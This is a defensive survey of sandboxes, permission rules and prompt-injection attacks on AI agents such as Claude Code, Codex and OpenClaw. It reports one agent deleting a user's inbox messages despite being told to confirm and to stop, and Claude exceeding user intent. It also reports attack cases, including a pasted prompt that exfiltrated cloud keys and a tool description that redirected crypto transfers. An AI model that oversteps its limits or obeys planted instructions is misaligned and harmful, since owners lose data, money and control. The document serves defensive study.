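The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so developers may be more careful with their real projects. But the testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The artificial setting could explain a low refusal rate throughout, but the decline is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

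Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI reports that with Auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than when users approve actions manually, and that the automated reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees. The companies' figures are not comparable because Anthropic measured the effect of a sandbox, while OpenAI measured the effect of replacing the human reviewer. Neither company's figures measure how many attacks were stopped.

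A model that decides which actions to allow also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is based on few cases, and the classifier has changed since. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks but arguably a step back for someone who reviewed every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people keep up such careful review for long.

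In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models rather than the classifier, since attacks on the same generation of Claude models without the extra safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

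A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the user's request has little evidence of an attack if someone has tricked the user into making that request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent cloud keys to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

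### Containers and virtual machines

Users who want a stronger boundary can run the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. A container gives programs their own files and network settings but shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so malware inside it has more to break through before it reaches the owner's system.

| | Built-in sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
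|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Shell commands and the programs they start | Everything the owner runs inside it, including hooks and local MCP servers | Everything the owner runs inside it, with a separate kernel |
| Strength | Weakest, since some parts of the agent run outside it | Stronger, if the owner shares few files with it | Strongest |
| Convenience | Uses the tools and files already on the computer | The owner must install tools and share the project folder | As for a container, and security software may not see inside |
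| Cost | Little delay | Some startup time and upkeep | A full system to start, with more memory and storage |

OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without using its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything the owner has put in the container, including Codex's login. The container therefore needs its own network limits. Anthropic recommends using Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode only in a container or virtual machine without internet access.

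OpenAI considered running Codex in a virtual machine on Windows. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's temporary virtual machine, because Codex needs to work with the user's actual project and tools, and because Windows Home does not include it. He also rejected AppContainer, which restricts an app to what its developer says it needs, because an agent's needs are hard to list in advance.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because it did not expect office workers to judge shell commands. The virtual machine could access only the folders the user had chosen, and the user's credentials stayed outside it. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer, and those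 servers now run like any other software the user installs.

Isolation also hid the agent from companies' security software, which could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened in it. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterward but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A container or virtual machine without personal credentials is better for unfamiliar code because it holds little for an attacker to steal. The built-in sandbox suits everyday work on a developer's own projects, where she is more likely to leave it on.

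### Attacks that get around the limits

An agent's sandbox does not contain malware that starts outside it. A malicious package that a developer installs from her own terminal has all the access of her account, even if Claude Code or Codex is running in a sandbox at the same time. The Nx malware arrived this way, so Gemini's folder limits restricted the agent's searches but not the malware's own code. An administrator who had disabled bypassPermissions would likewise have blocked only the agent's part of such a theft.

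Some parts of Claude Code also run outside its sandbox. Hooks and local MCP servers have the user's full access even when the sandbox is on, and the built-in tools for reading files and web pages follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's limits. So the agent may still be able to open a file with its file tool after the user has blocked shell commands from reading it. To cover all of these, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container or in the standalone version of its sandbox, which can enclose any program.

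The sandboxes themselves have had flaws, so users should install updates promptly. Anthropic says its failures came mostly from the parts it built itself rather than from well-tested components such as those in the operating system.

A sandbox that works perfectly can still let data out through an allowed website. The Nx malware uploaded stolen files to GitHub, which many developers would have to allow for their work. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the site's name, not the contents of encrypted requests. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can let an attacker send data out.

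PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork used Anthropic's own service in this way. Anthropic fixed it by adding a proxy that inspects requests to the service and accepts only those carrying Cowork's session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic could add this check because it runs the service and issues the tokens. A user who lets sandboxed commands reach GitHub usually has no such check, so it is safer to keep keys and private files where those commands cannot read them.

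## OpenClaw: limiting an assistant that is always on

A coding agent usually works in one project folder for someone sitting at the computer, so a sandbox can confine it to that folder with little disruption. A personal assistant such as OpenClaw is harder to confine. It runs day and night, takes instructions through messaging apps, remembers earlier conversations and holds logins for many services. Much of its work happens inside those services, where limits on local file access have no effect.

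*OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) gives two examples of everyday use. In one, the assistant watches an inbox for emails from a school and messages the parent on Telegram when homework is due. In the other, the owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad she bought for their father, and the assistant finds the receipt in her email and sends him the answer. The second task has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, since the assistant reads private mail, handles text from other people and sends messages.

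Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. The project became Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and finally OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and handed the project to a nonprofit foundation. Around that time, a maintainer known as Shadow warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0, released on August 30, made installation much easier, so the program may now reach more people without that skill.

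### Who may give it orders

OpenClaw's maintainers advise owners to decide first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and to consider the model last, assuming that an attacker can manipulate it. They say that in most failures, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

OpenClaw sends an unknown sender a pairing code that expires after an hour, and it ignores the sender until the owner approves the request. The owner can also choose to accept messages only from a fixed list of people. In group chats, the assistant normally responds only if the group is approved and someone mentions it.

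The Gateway, OpenClaw's central program, normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but OpenClaw's ready-made container images are an exception. An owner who moves the assistant into a container for safety therefore has to check who can connect to the Gateway.

Anyone the owner approves to message the assistant shares its authority and can ask it to use most of its tools, although only the owner can have it schedule tasks or change its settings. The maintainers support using each Gateway for one person or one group of people who trust each other. People who do not trust each other need separate Gateways, preferably under separate user accounts or on separate computers.

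A message from an approved sender can still expose the model to hostile instructions, because by default the model also sees quoted text and earlier messages in the thread, which may come from people the owner never approved. Emails and web pages carry the same risk. The maintainers suggest having a second agent, with no tools, read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. A hostile instruction could survive in the summary, but the attacker would have less control over its wording.

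### What it can do with an order

OpenClaw is much less strict about what the assistant does once it has an order. By default, the assistant runs shell commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval. The maintainers call this "intentional UX" and do not consider it a vulnerability in itself, because they assume a single trusted owner is in charge. That assumption fails when a malicious skill or a stranger's email influences the agent.

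OpenClaw's maintainers describe its settings as "conservative defaults" and tell owners who keep them that they are "in good shape". That description fits the rules on who can contact the assistant, but not the assistant's access to the computer.

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. If the owner turns it on, the assistant's tools normally run in a Docker container that cannot access the assistant's usual workspace. OpenClaw also blocks certain folders from being shared with the container, including several that often hold keys. The Gateway runs outside the container, and plugins run as part of the Gateway, so a malicious plugin has the Gateway's access even with the sandbox on. Running the whole Gateway in a container would confine its plugins too.

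OpenClaw prevents the agent from using its settings tool to loosen the rules on shell commands. But an agent with an unrestricted shell could probably edit the settings file directly, so this protection is much more effective with the sandbox on.

The maintainers also advise using the strongest available model for any assistant that has tools, because smaller models are easier to hijack. Yet OpenClaw has been making small models easier to use. According to the notes for a September release, *v2026.9.2*, setup can now recommend a model that runs on the owner's computer if it has at least 8 gigabytes of memory. Setup checks that the model can use a tool before making it the default, but this check does not test whether the model resists hostile instructions. An owner who chooses a local model to keep her data private may therefore get an assistant that is easier to hijack.

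### How it stores secrets

OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* distinguishes protected secrets from values marked as agent-readable. OpenClaw does not display a protected secret again after the owner saves it, and by default does not pass it to the commands the agent runs. It passes agent-readable values to those commands in plain text, so the agent can print them or send them elsewhere.

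An optional proxy lets commands use protected secrets through placeholders, like those in Claude Code, without exposing the secrets to the commands. The owner chooses the sites where each secret may be used.

The proxy is off by default. Even when turned on, it does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing a key at the site it is meant for. For example, if a key allows the assistant to delete mail, an attacker who controls the assistant could delete mail without learning the key.

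The owner can also give the proxy a list of approved sites for all other traffic, but a program can ignore the proxy and connect directly. A sandbox with its own network limits would be a stronger barrier, but OpenClaw does not supply secrets from this store to sandboxed commands. A command that needs one of these secrets has to run outside the sandbox, or the owner has to provide the secret some other way.

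### The Register's criticisms of version 2.0

The Register reviewed version 2.0 the day after its release. It criticized OpenClaw for leaving the sandbox off and for storing passwords and keys unencrypted on disk. It also found that the new shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent, lacked limits on file and network access. It concluded that OpenClaw had become easier to install but was "not bringing security by default along with that accessibility".

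The maintainers acknowledge in their documentation that OpenClaw does not encrypt the stored values. It keeps them in an ordinary database file that only the owner's user account can open, and the maintainers direct anyone who needs stronger protection to an outside vault such as 1Password. They defend the other defaults, as they defend running commands without approval, on the grounds that a personal assistant has one trusted owner.

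Version 2.0 did improve security in other ways. TechSpot notes that owners can now enter a password without it appearing in the chat or reaching the model, and that a one-time approval expires if an automated task changes its behavior. According to the version 2.0 release notes, *v2026.8.1*, an approval now applies only to the exact command, conversation and person it was meant for.

Some of these changes match problems that Trail of Bits found in an audit of OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two high-severity and none critical. A recurring problem was that OpenClaw checked a permission at the start of a task but did not apply it properly to later steps. The maintainers fixed everything they considered actionable.

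The audit does not settle The Register's complaint about defaults. The maintainers treat a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also bypasses a security control, and an injection cannot bypass a sandbox that the owner never turned on.

As far as the evidence shows, releases after 2.0 did not change the two main defaults. The September documentation still described the secret store as unencrypted. In late October, ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarized one user's test of version 2026.9.3, in which the sandbox was off and the agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace. This is how OpenClaw normally works without a sandbox, although ClawBeat calls it a critical vulnerability. OpenClaw's audit tool had warned the user that a small model had web access and no sandbox.

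OpenClaw has loosened one default. In July, an agent with tools for reading saved conversations could by default see only its current conversation and those of any helper agents it had started. Since version 2026.9.2, it can also read other agents' conversations on the same Gateway, including those of other users, unless the owner restricts this. An owner might run one agent for private matters and another to answer customers. If the second agent has these tools, someone who hijacks it could now read what the owner told the first.

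### What an infostealer gains

In February 2026, security researchers found that ordinary infostealers had copied OpenClaw settings and tokens from infected computers. OpenClaw keeps much of what the thieves wanted in files that any program running under the owner's account can read, so, unlike the Nx malware, the infostealers did not need to give the agent instructions.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that someone with access to these files could take over accounts, send messages and steal data from every connected chat service. How much a thief gains depends on what the files contain.

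| What the thief copies | What it allows | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | Full control of the assistant | By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the owner's computer |
| Logins for messaging services | Reading and sending messages through the connected accounts | The owner can revoke the login |
| Keys for AI services | Running models at the owner's expense | The owner can replace the key, and some services cap spending |
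| Saved conversations | Reading private messages and any passwords in them | The owner can change the passwords but cannot recover the private messages |

A stolen Gateway token is therefore most dangerous if the owner has opened the Gateway to the internet, or if the thief still has malware on the owner's computer. The thief can use stolen messaging logins and AI keys from anywhere.

The maintainers recommend encrypting the whole disk, which protects the data on a laptop stolen while switched off. It does not stop an infostealer, because the computer decrypts files for any program the owner's account runs. Encrypting the secret store separately, as The Register called for, would help only if the malware could not read the key. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends the operating system's own password store, which can be harder to steal from than a folder of text files.

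At the end of February, OpenClaw added tools for moving keys out of its settings and into external stores, according to *npm openclaw 2026.2.26*. The tools can also search for readable copies left behind. An owner whose files have leaked should stop the Gateway and replace its token, then replace the keys and logins for every connected service. The maintainers also suggest checking for recent settings changes that might have widened the assistant's access.

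### Alternatives with isolation built in

NanoClaw, a smaller assistant, runs its agents in containers as part of its basic design. VentureBeat compared it with OpenClaw 2.0 and concluded that NanoClaw offered attackers fewer ways in and might suit organizations that want a narrower security boundary.

OpenClaw can use containers too, so the main difference is in the default settings. A hijacked NanoClaw agent would have to get out of its container to reach the rest of the computer, whereas a hijacked OpenClaw agent with default settings starts with the owner's access. But a container does not protect the accounts an owner connects to the agent. If she gives a NanoClaw agent her email login, anyone who hijacks the agent can use her email.

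NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with limits on files and network access. The agent needs a person's permission to contact any site that is not on an approved list. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) shows that in April the default list included GitHub, npm and Telegram. As with Claude Code's sandbox, an attacker could use an allowed site to get data out, so an owner should remove from the list any sites she does not need.

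### Companies and governments

Krebs on Security (2026) observed in March that assistants like OpenClaw were making it harder to tell a trusted co-worker from an insider threat. Institutions have mostly responded by keeping these assistants off ordinary work computers.

In February, Microsoft advised running OpenClaw only on an isolated computer or virtual machine, with separate accounts that have few rights. That month, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the program to a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing its own OpenClaw-based desktop, called ClawPilot, so it evidently objected to how people were running such agents rather than to the agents themselves.

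In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of data leaks and unauthorized deletion. Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centers, meanwhile, announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw. The two policies can coexist because a start-up testing an assistant may risk mainly its own data, whereas a bank would risk other people's money and records.

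Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that IT departments in most organizations ban programs like OpenClaw by default. Lin bases this claim on feedback from organizations, not a survey, and uses it to introduce a product meant to change those departments' minds. OpenClaw Enterprise separates trusted from untrusted work and adds sandboxing, detailed permissions and reviews by a language model. In September, the project team considered it ready for internal trials, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year.

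A ban may also be hard to enforce. Fortune (2026) reports that Ben Seri of the security company Zafran saw little chance of suppressing people's curiosity about OpenClaw. If employees install it on their own laptops and connect their work email, the company has less control than if it had set up an isolated computer for them.

### Broad access or narrow credentials

The best argument against strict limits is that an assistant is useful because it has access to so much. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune that the fundamental tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

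OpenAI's own use of OpenClaw shows how limits would make an agent less useful. Lin quotes an employee who praises an internal agent with access to the company's code, logs and conversations. When someone mentions a fault in a chat, the agent finds the cause, writes a fix and adds it to the product. With read-only access, the agent could still find the cause, but a person would have to do the rest.

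Many tasks need far less access. An assistant that watches for school emails, for example, only needs to read one mailbox and message one parent. The parent could forward the school's emails to a separate mailbox, let the assistant read only that mailbox, and turn off its shell and browser. A hostile email might still produce a false reminder about homework, but the assistant would have no other private mail to reveal and could message only the parent.

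The question about the iPad is harder because the assistant has to search the owner's main mailbox and write to someone else. She could let it search and draft a reply, then send the message herself. This takes her a few seconds and gives her a chance to notice if the reply contains something her brother did not ask for.

Running the assistant on a separate computer prevents a malicious skill there from reading the files on the owner's laptop, and prevents an infostealer on the laptop from copying the assistant's tokens. But much of this benefit disappears if the owner logs the assistant in to her main accounts, because a hijacker can then reach her mail and cloud files without touching the laptop. OpenClaw's maintainers advise companies to give a shared assistant its own computer, browser profile and accounts, and never to log it in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. They also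 suggest a separate phone number for assistants that use WhatsApp or Signal.

If an assistant must use one of the owner's accounts, she can at least control when it logs in. 1Password says it offers a service for Claude in which a person approves each release of a password, the password works for one session, and the model never sees it. This method works better when the owner is at her computer than overnight, when nobody is awake to approve a login. It also controls only the login, so a hijacked agent could misuse the account until the session ends.

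Separate accounts with few rights are therefore the better starting point for an assistant that is always on, because they limit the damage from a malicious skill, a hostile email or a stolen token. An owner can still grant broader access for a task she starts and watches, then withdraw it when the task is finished. Scheduled jobs need the tightest limits, because a hijacker could use them for hours before the owner notices.

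## Permission rules for individual tools and skills

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to everything an agent runs, so a skill that needs only calendar access gets the same permissions as one that edits code. Several research teams have proposed giving each tool or add-on its own limits. In tests, such limits stopped many attacks that tried to access something the task didn't require. They were much less effective against attacks that misused access the task did require, as postmark-mcp did when it copied its users' email.

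### Progent: a rule for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts a checker between an agent and its tools. Before a tool call runs, the checker compares the tool's name and the details of the request with a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. For example, a rule can let the agent send Slack messages only to its owner's account. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the checker also blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

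Ordinary code checks actions against the permission rules, so hostile text cannot persuade the checker to ignore one. An instruction to the model is a much weaker protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

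Different tasks need different tools, so Progent has a language model write rules for each task, based on the user's request. Companies, developers and users can add permanent rules. The model can also propose changes during the task. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to summarize other messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account.

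An attacker could exploit these updates by planting a request for more access in an email. Progent therefore applies an update automatically only if the new rules allow no tool calls that the current rules block. Formally, the new rules *P*′ must satisfy *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow. A program called a solver checks this mathematically, and any update that fails needs approval. In the example, permission to use Slack needs approval, but limiting the messages to the user's own account does not.

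Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated tasks that contained prompt injections. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defense, which removed whole tools before each AgentDojo task, stopped fewer attacks and caused more legitimate tasks to fail because it could not allow a tool for one purpose and block it for another.

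These tests approved every request for more access, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates did not depend on anyone refusing a request. Rules written at the start of a task cut the AgentDojo attack rate to 2.5% even when they were never updated. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. This is a concern for marketplaces where attackers copy popular skills, as they did with Paperclip. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile tool results could loosen the rules during an update. The approval step prevents this loosening only if someone rejects the bad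 updates.

Progent also cannot monitor what a tool does after receiving a request, so it would not have stopped postmark-mcp. Users can add Progent to an existing agent as a proxy, but the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent, which in a coding agent can include the shell. Developers can cover built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's code.

### AgentBound: permission lists for MCP servers

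*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) limits what the program behind a tool, the MCP server, can access. Each server comes with a permission list modeled on an Android app's. The list describes the server's purpose and names the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and websites. AgentBound runs the server in its own container, which blocks access to everything else.

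The server's developer is responsible for the list, but a language model can draft it. Bühler and colleagues produced drafts for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers. Of those developers, 17 accepted the draft, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not answer. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on few replies.

The researchers also wrote their own lists for 48 servers, and 28 of the drafts matched exactly. The other 20 drafts contained 29 differences, of which 23 were missing permissions. A missing permission would make a legitimate function fail until someone corrected the list, but the researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks failed in practice. Delay averaged less than a millisecond per operation once a server had started.

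According to the drafts, 83% of the 296 servers needed to connect to the network, 74% needed to read files, and 80% needed to read environment variables, where developers often keep keys. Many servers therefore need the same general permissions as an attacker would need to steal those keys, so most of the protection comes from limiting each server to particular folders, variables and websites.

Bühler and colleagues built a server that tried to steal a login key. With no restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. When its network access was blocked, it could still read the key but could not send it. When its file access was also restricted, it could not read the key.

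In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped all the attacks in eight, some in a ninth, and none in the other five. One of those five, a server for telling the time, had a tool description containing instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers it made with a different tool. AgentBound did not stop this attack because the time server and the payment tool both stayed within their own permissions.

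AgentBound also leaves a gap during installation, because it downloads and installs a server's package before it turns on the network limits. A malicious installation script, like the one in Nx, would run inside the container but with unrestricted network access, so it might be able to send out any keys already there.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

SkillFortify, the formal checker described by Bhardwaj, examines a skill before installation. The skill's author declares its required level of access (none, read, write or admin) to each of eight resources, including files, the network and the shell. The checker infers the skill's actual needs from its instructions and code. For example, a web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. The skill fails if the inferred level is higher than the declared level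 for any resource.

Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes the checker cannot exceed its declared access, but the proof covers only operations the checker can find in the skill's files. A skill that assembles a command while running, or downloads one later, could still exceed its declared access. Bhardwaj has designed a sandbox to enforce declarations while skills run but has not built it.

The declarations are also broad. They record that a skill uses the network but not which sites it contacts, so a weather skill with an accurate declaration could still send the owner's data to an attacker.

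SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in a generated test set and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. However, ordinary pattern matching was enough to catch all 250, so the test provides no evidence that comparing declared and actual access catches more attacks. The harmless skills were easy cases because the program that generated them left out anything suspicious. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. As of February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace did not require skills to declare their access, so a checker would often have had no declaration to compare with a skill's actual access.

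### A permission list for a calendar skill

Suppose a developer installs a skill that books meetings. It contains written instructions and a local MCP server with two tools, one for reading her calendar and one for creating events. Its permission list could look like this:

| Resource | What the skill may do |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Read and create events in her work calendar |
| Invitations | Invite people who are already in her contacts |
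| Network | Connect to the calendar service only |
| Files | Nothing |
| Shell | Nothing |

She asks the agent to book half an hour with a colleague on Thursday. The agent reads Thursday's events, finds a gap and creates an event with the colleague invited. The list allows both calls, so neither needs her approval.

An attacker then tampers with an update to the skill. The new instructions tell the agent to open the file that holds her cloud keys, supposedly to confirm her identity. Progent's checker blocks the request because no rule for this task allows the agent to read files. The agent can still book the meeting.

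The attacker could instead have the server's code steal the key. The agent would make no suspicious call, so Progent would have nothing to block. AgentBound would stop this version because the server's container would not include the key file. SkillFortify might catch either version before installation because the skill declares no file access, but only if the attempt to open the file is visible in the instructions or code.

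The refusal also depends on what else the task requires. If the developer asked the agent to attach notes from her home folder, a loose rule might allow it to read the whole folder, including the keys. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore judges a skill's permissions against each task. An action is excessive if the user's request does not authorize it or the task does not need it, even if the same action would be fine in another task.

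A permitted action can still do harm. The tampered skill could copy details of a confidential meeting into an invitation, which the calendar service would deliver. The rule about contacts would stop the invitation from reaching a stranger, but it would also stop her from booking a first meeting with a new client. She could have the agent ask her about new addresses, but she would then have to answer more prompts.

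### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler because it needs no list of individual tool calls. It applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

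An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, and Microsoft later recommended it for agents in build systems.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, has access to the owner's inbox and sends replies. Removing any one of these properties prevents an attacker from using a hostile email to steal the inbox's contents. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

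The calendar skill can have all three properties too, because anyone may be able to send the developer an invitation containing hostile text. She could hide invitations that come from unknown senders, or approve each new event herself.

An agent can also switch properties during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before opening internal files. A hostile web page could still distort its work, but the agent could no longer send the files out.

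The owner has to apply the rule to all of an agent's add-ons together. A web search tool and an email tool may each look safe, but an agent with both can read a hostile page and follow its instructions to forward private mail. An unreviewed skill also counts as untrusted input, since the agent reads its instructions. The rule does not protect against malicious code in the skill, so the owner still needs limits like AgentBound's.

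Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it works poorly for background tasks, which approval requests would interrupt. Always-on assistants such as OpenClaw do much of their work in the background.

### What phones and browsers suggest

Android originally required people to accept an app's whole permission list before installing it. Since 2015, apps have requested sensitive permissions while in use. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), this makes the reason for a request clearer but can produce more prompts, and people who face too many prompts often grant too much access.

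Better wording in approval prompts may help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Yan tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

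The group with rules did worst at blocking unwanted actions. Its block rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed each action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. About 60% of the unwanted actions (148) went through, and participants had approved 133 of them.

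Participants risked none of their own money or data, and the unwanted actions came from the agent's overreach, not an attacker. The groups also differed in several ways, so the study does not show that the rules caused the worse result. Still, it suggests that a permission system should not rely on ordinary users to write strict rules. A marketplace or employer could supply a narrow list and let users loosen it for particular tasks.

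In 2011, researchers showed that an Android app without a permission could get another app with that permission to act on its behalf. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, see the same problem in agents that delegate work. AgentBound's time server similarly had no access to the user's money but could influence an agent that did.

A permission list offers little protection when the permissions are very broad, as with browser extensions. Many extensions can read and change every page a user visits. Chrome requires users to approve an update that needs significant new permissions, but an extension that already has this access can become malicious without needing any new ones.

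Wei and Xiong argue that permissions should describe effects, such as what data the agent may disclose, to whom, and how much money it may spend. They point out that a user's instruction to send one summary to Alice can become a general permission to send mail by the time it reaches the email service, which checks only that the agent's credential is valid. Their model would carry the original limit through each step, but they have not measured how it works in a deployed system.

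*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterward what had happened.

### What products had adopted by late 2026

The main coding agents now have permission rules for individual tools. According to Yan, Claude Code has "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules that can cover tools, commands, file paths, websites and MCP servers. Codex combines fixed rules with approval settings and its sandbox. These rules resemble Progent's, but Progent also has a model write new rules for each task and uses a solver to check every update.

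Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT in May and June 2026. They found that the products often made users choose between frequent prompts and a model that reviewed actions with little explanation. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The products did let users change their permissions over time. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals, most of which overlooked such changes. None of the proposals fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement without AI.

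Claude Code did not use AgentBound's approach by default, since it still ran local MCP servers outside its sandbox with the user's full access. Bühler and colleagues note that the MCP standard leaves enforcement to the application. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a similar system for skills, with a declared list of permissions and checks while the skill runs.

Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 remote MCP servers, which found that about 41% offered tools without requiring a login. A login alone would not determine what an agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized.

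ClawHub has adopted part of SkillFortify's idea, since SkillSpector checks each skill against its stated purpose. But the result of this check does not limit what the skill can do after installation.

GitHub's restricted system for running agents in build jobs comes close to following the Rule of Two. These limits are easier to apply to a build job than to a personal assistant because a build job has a narrow purpose.
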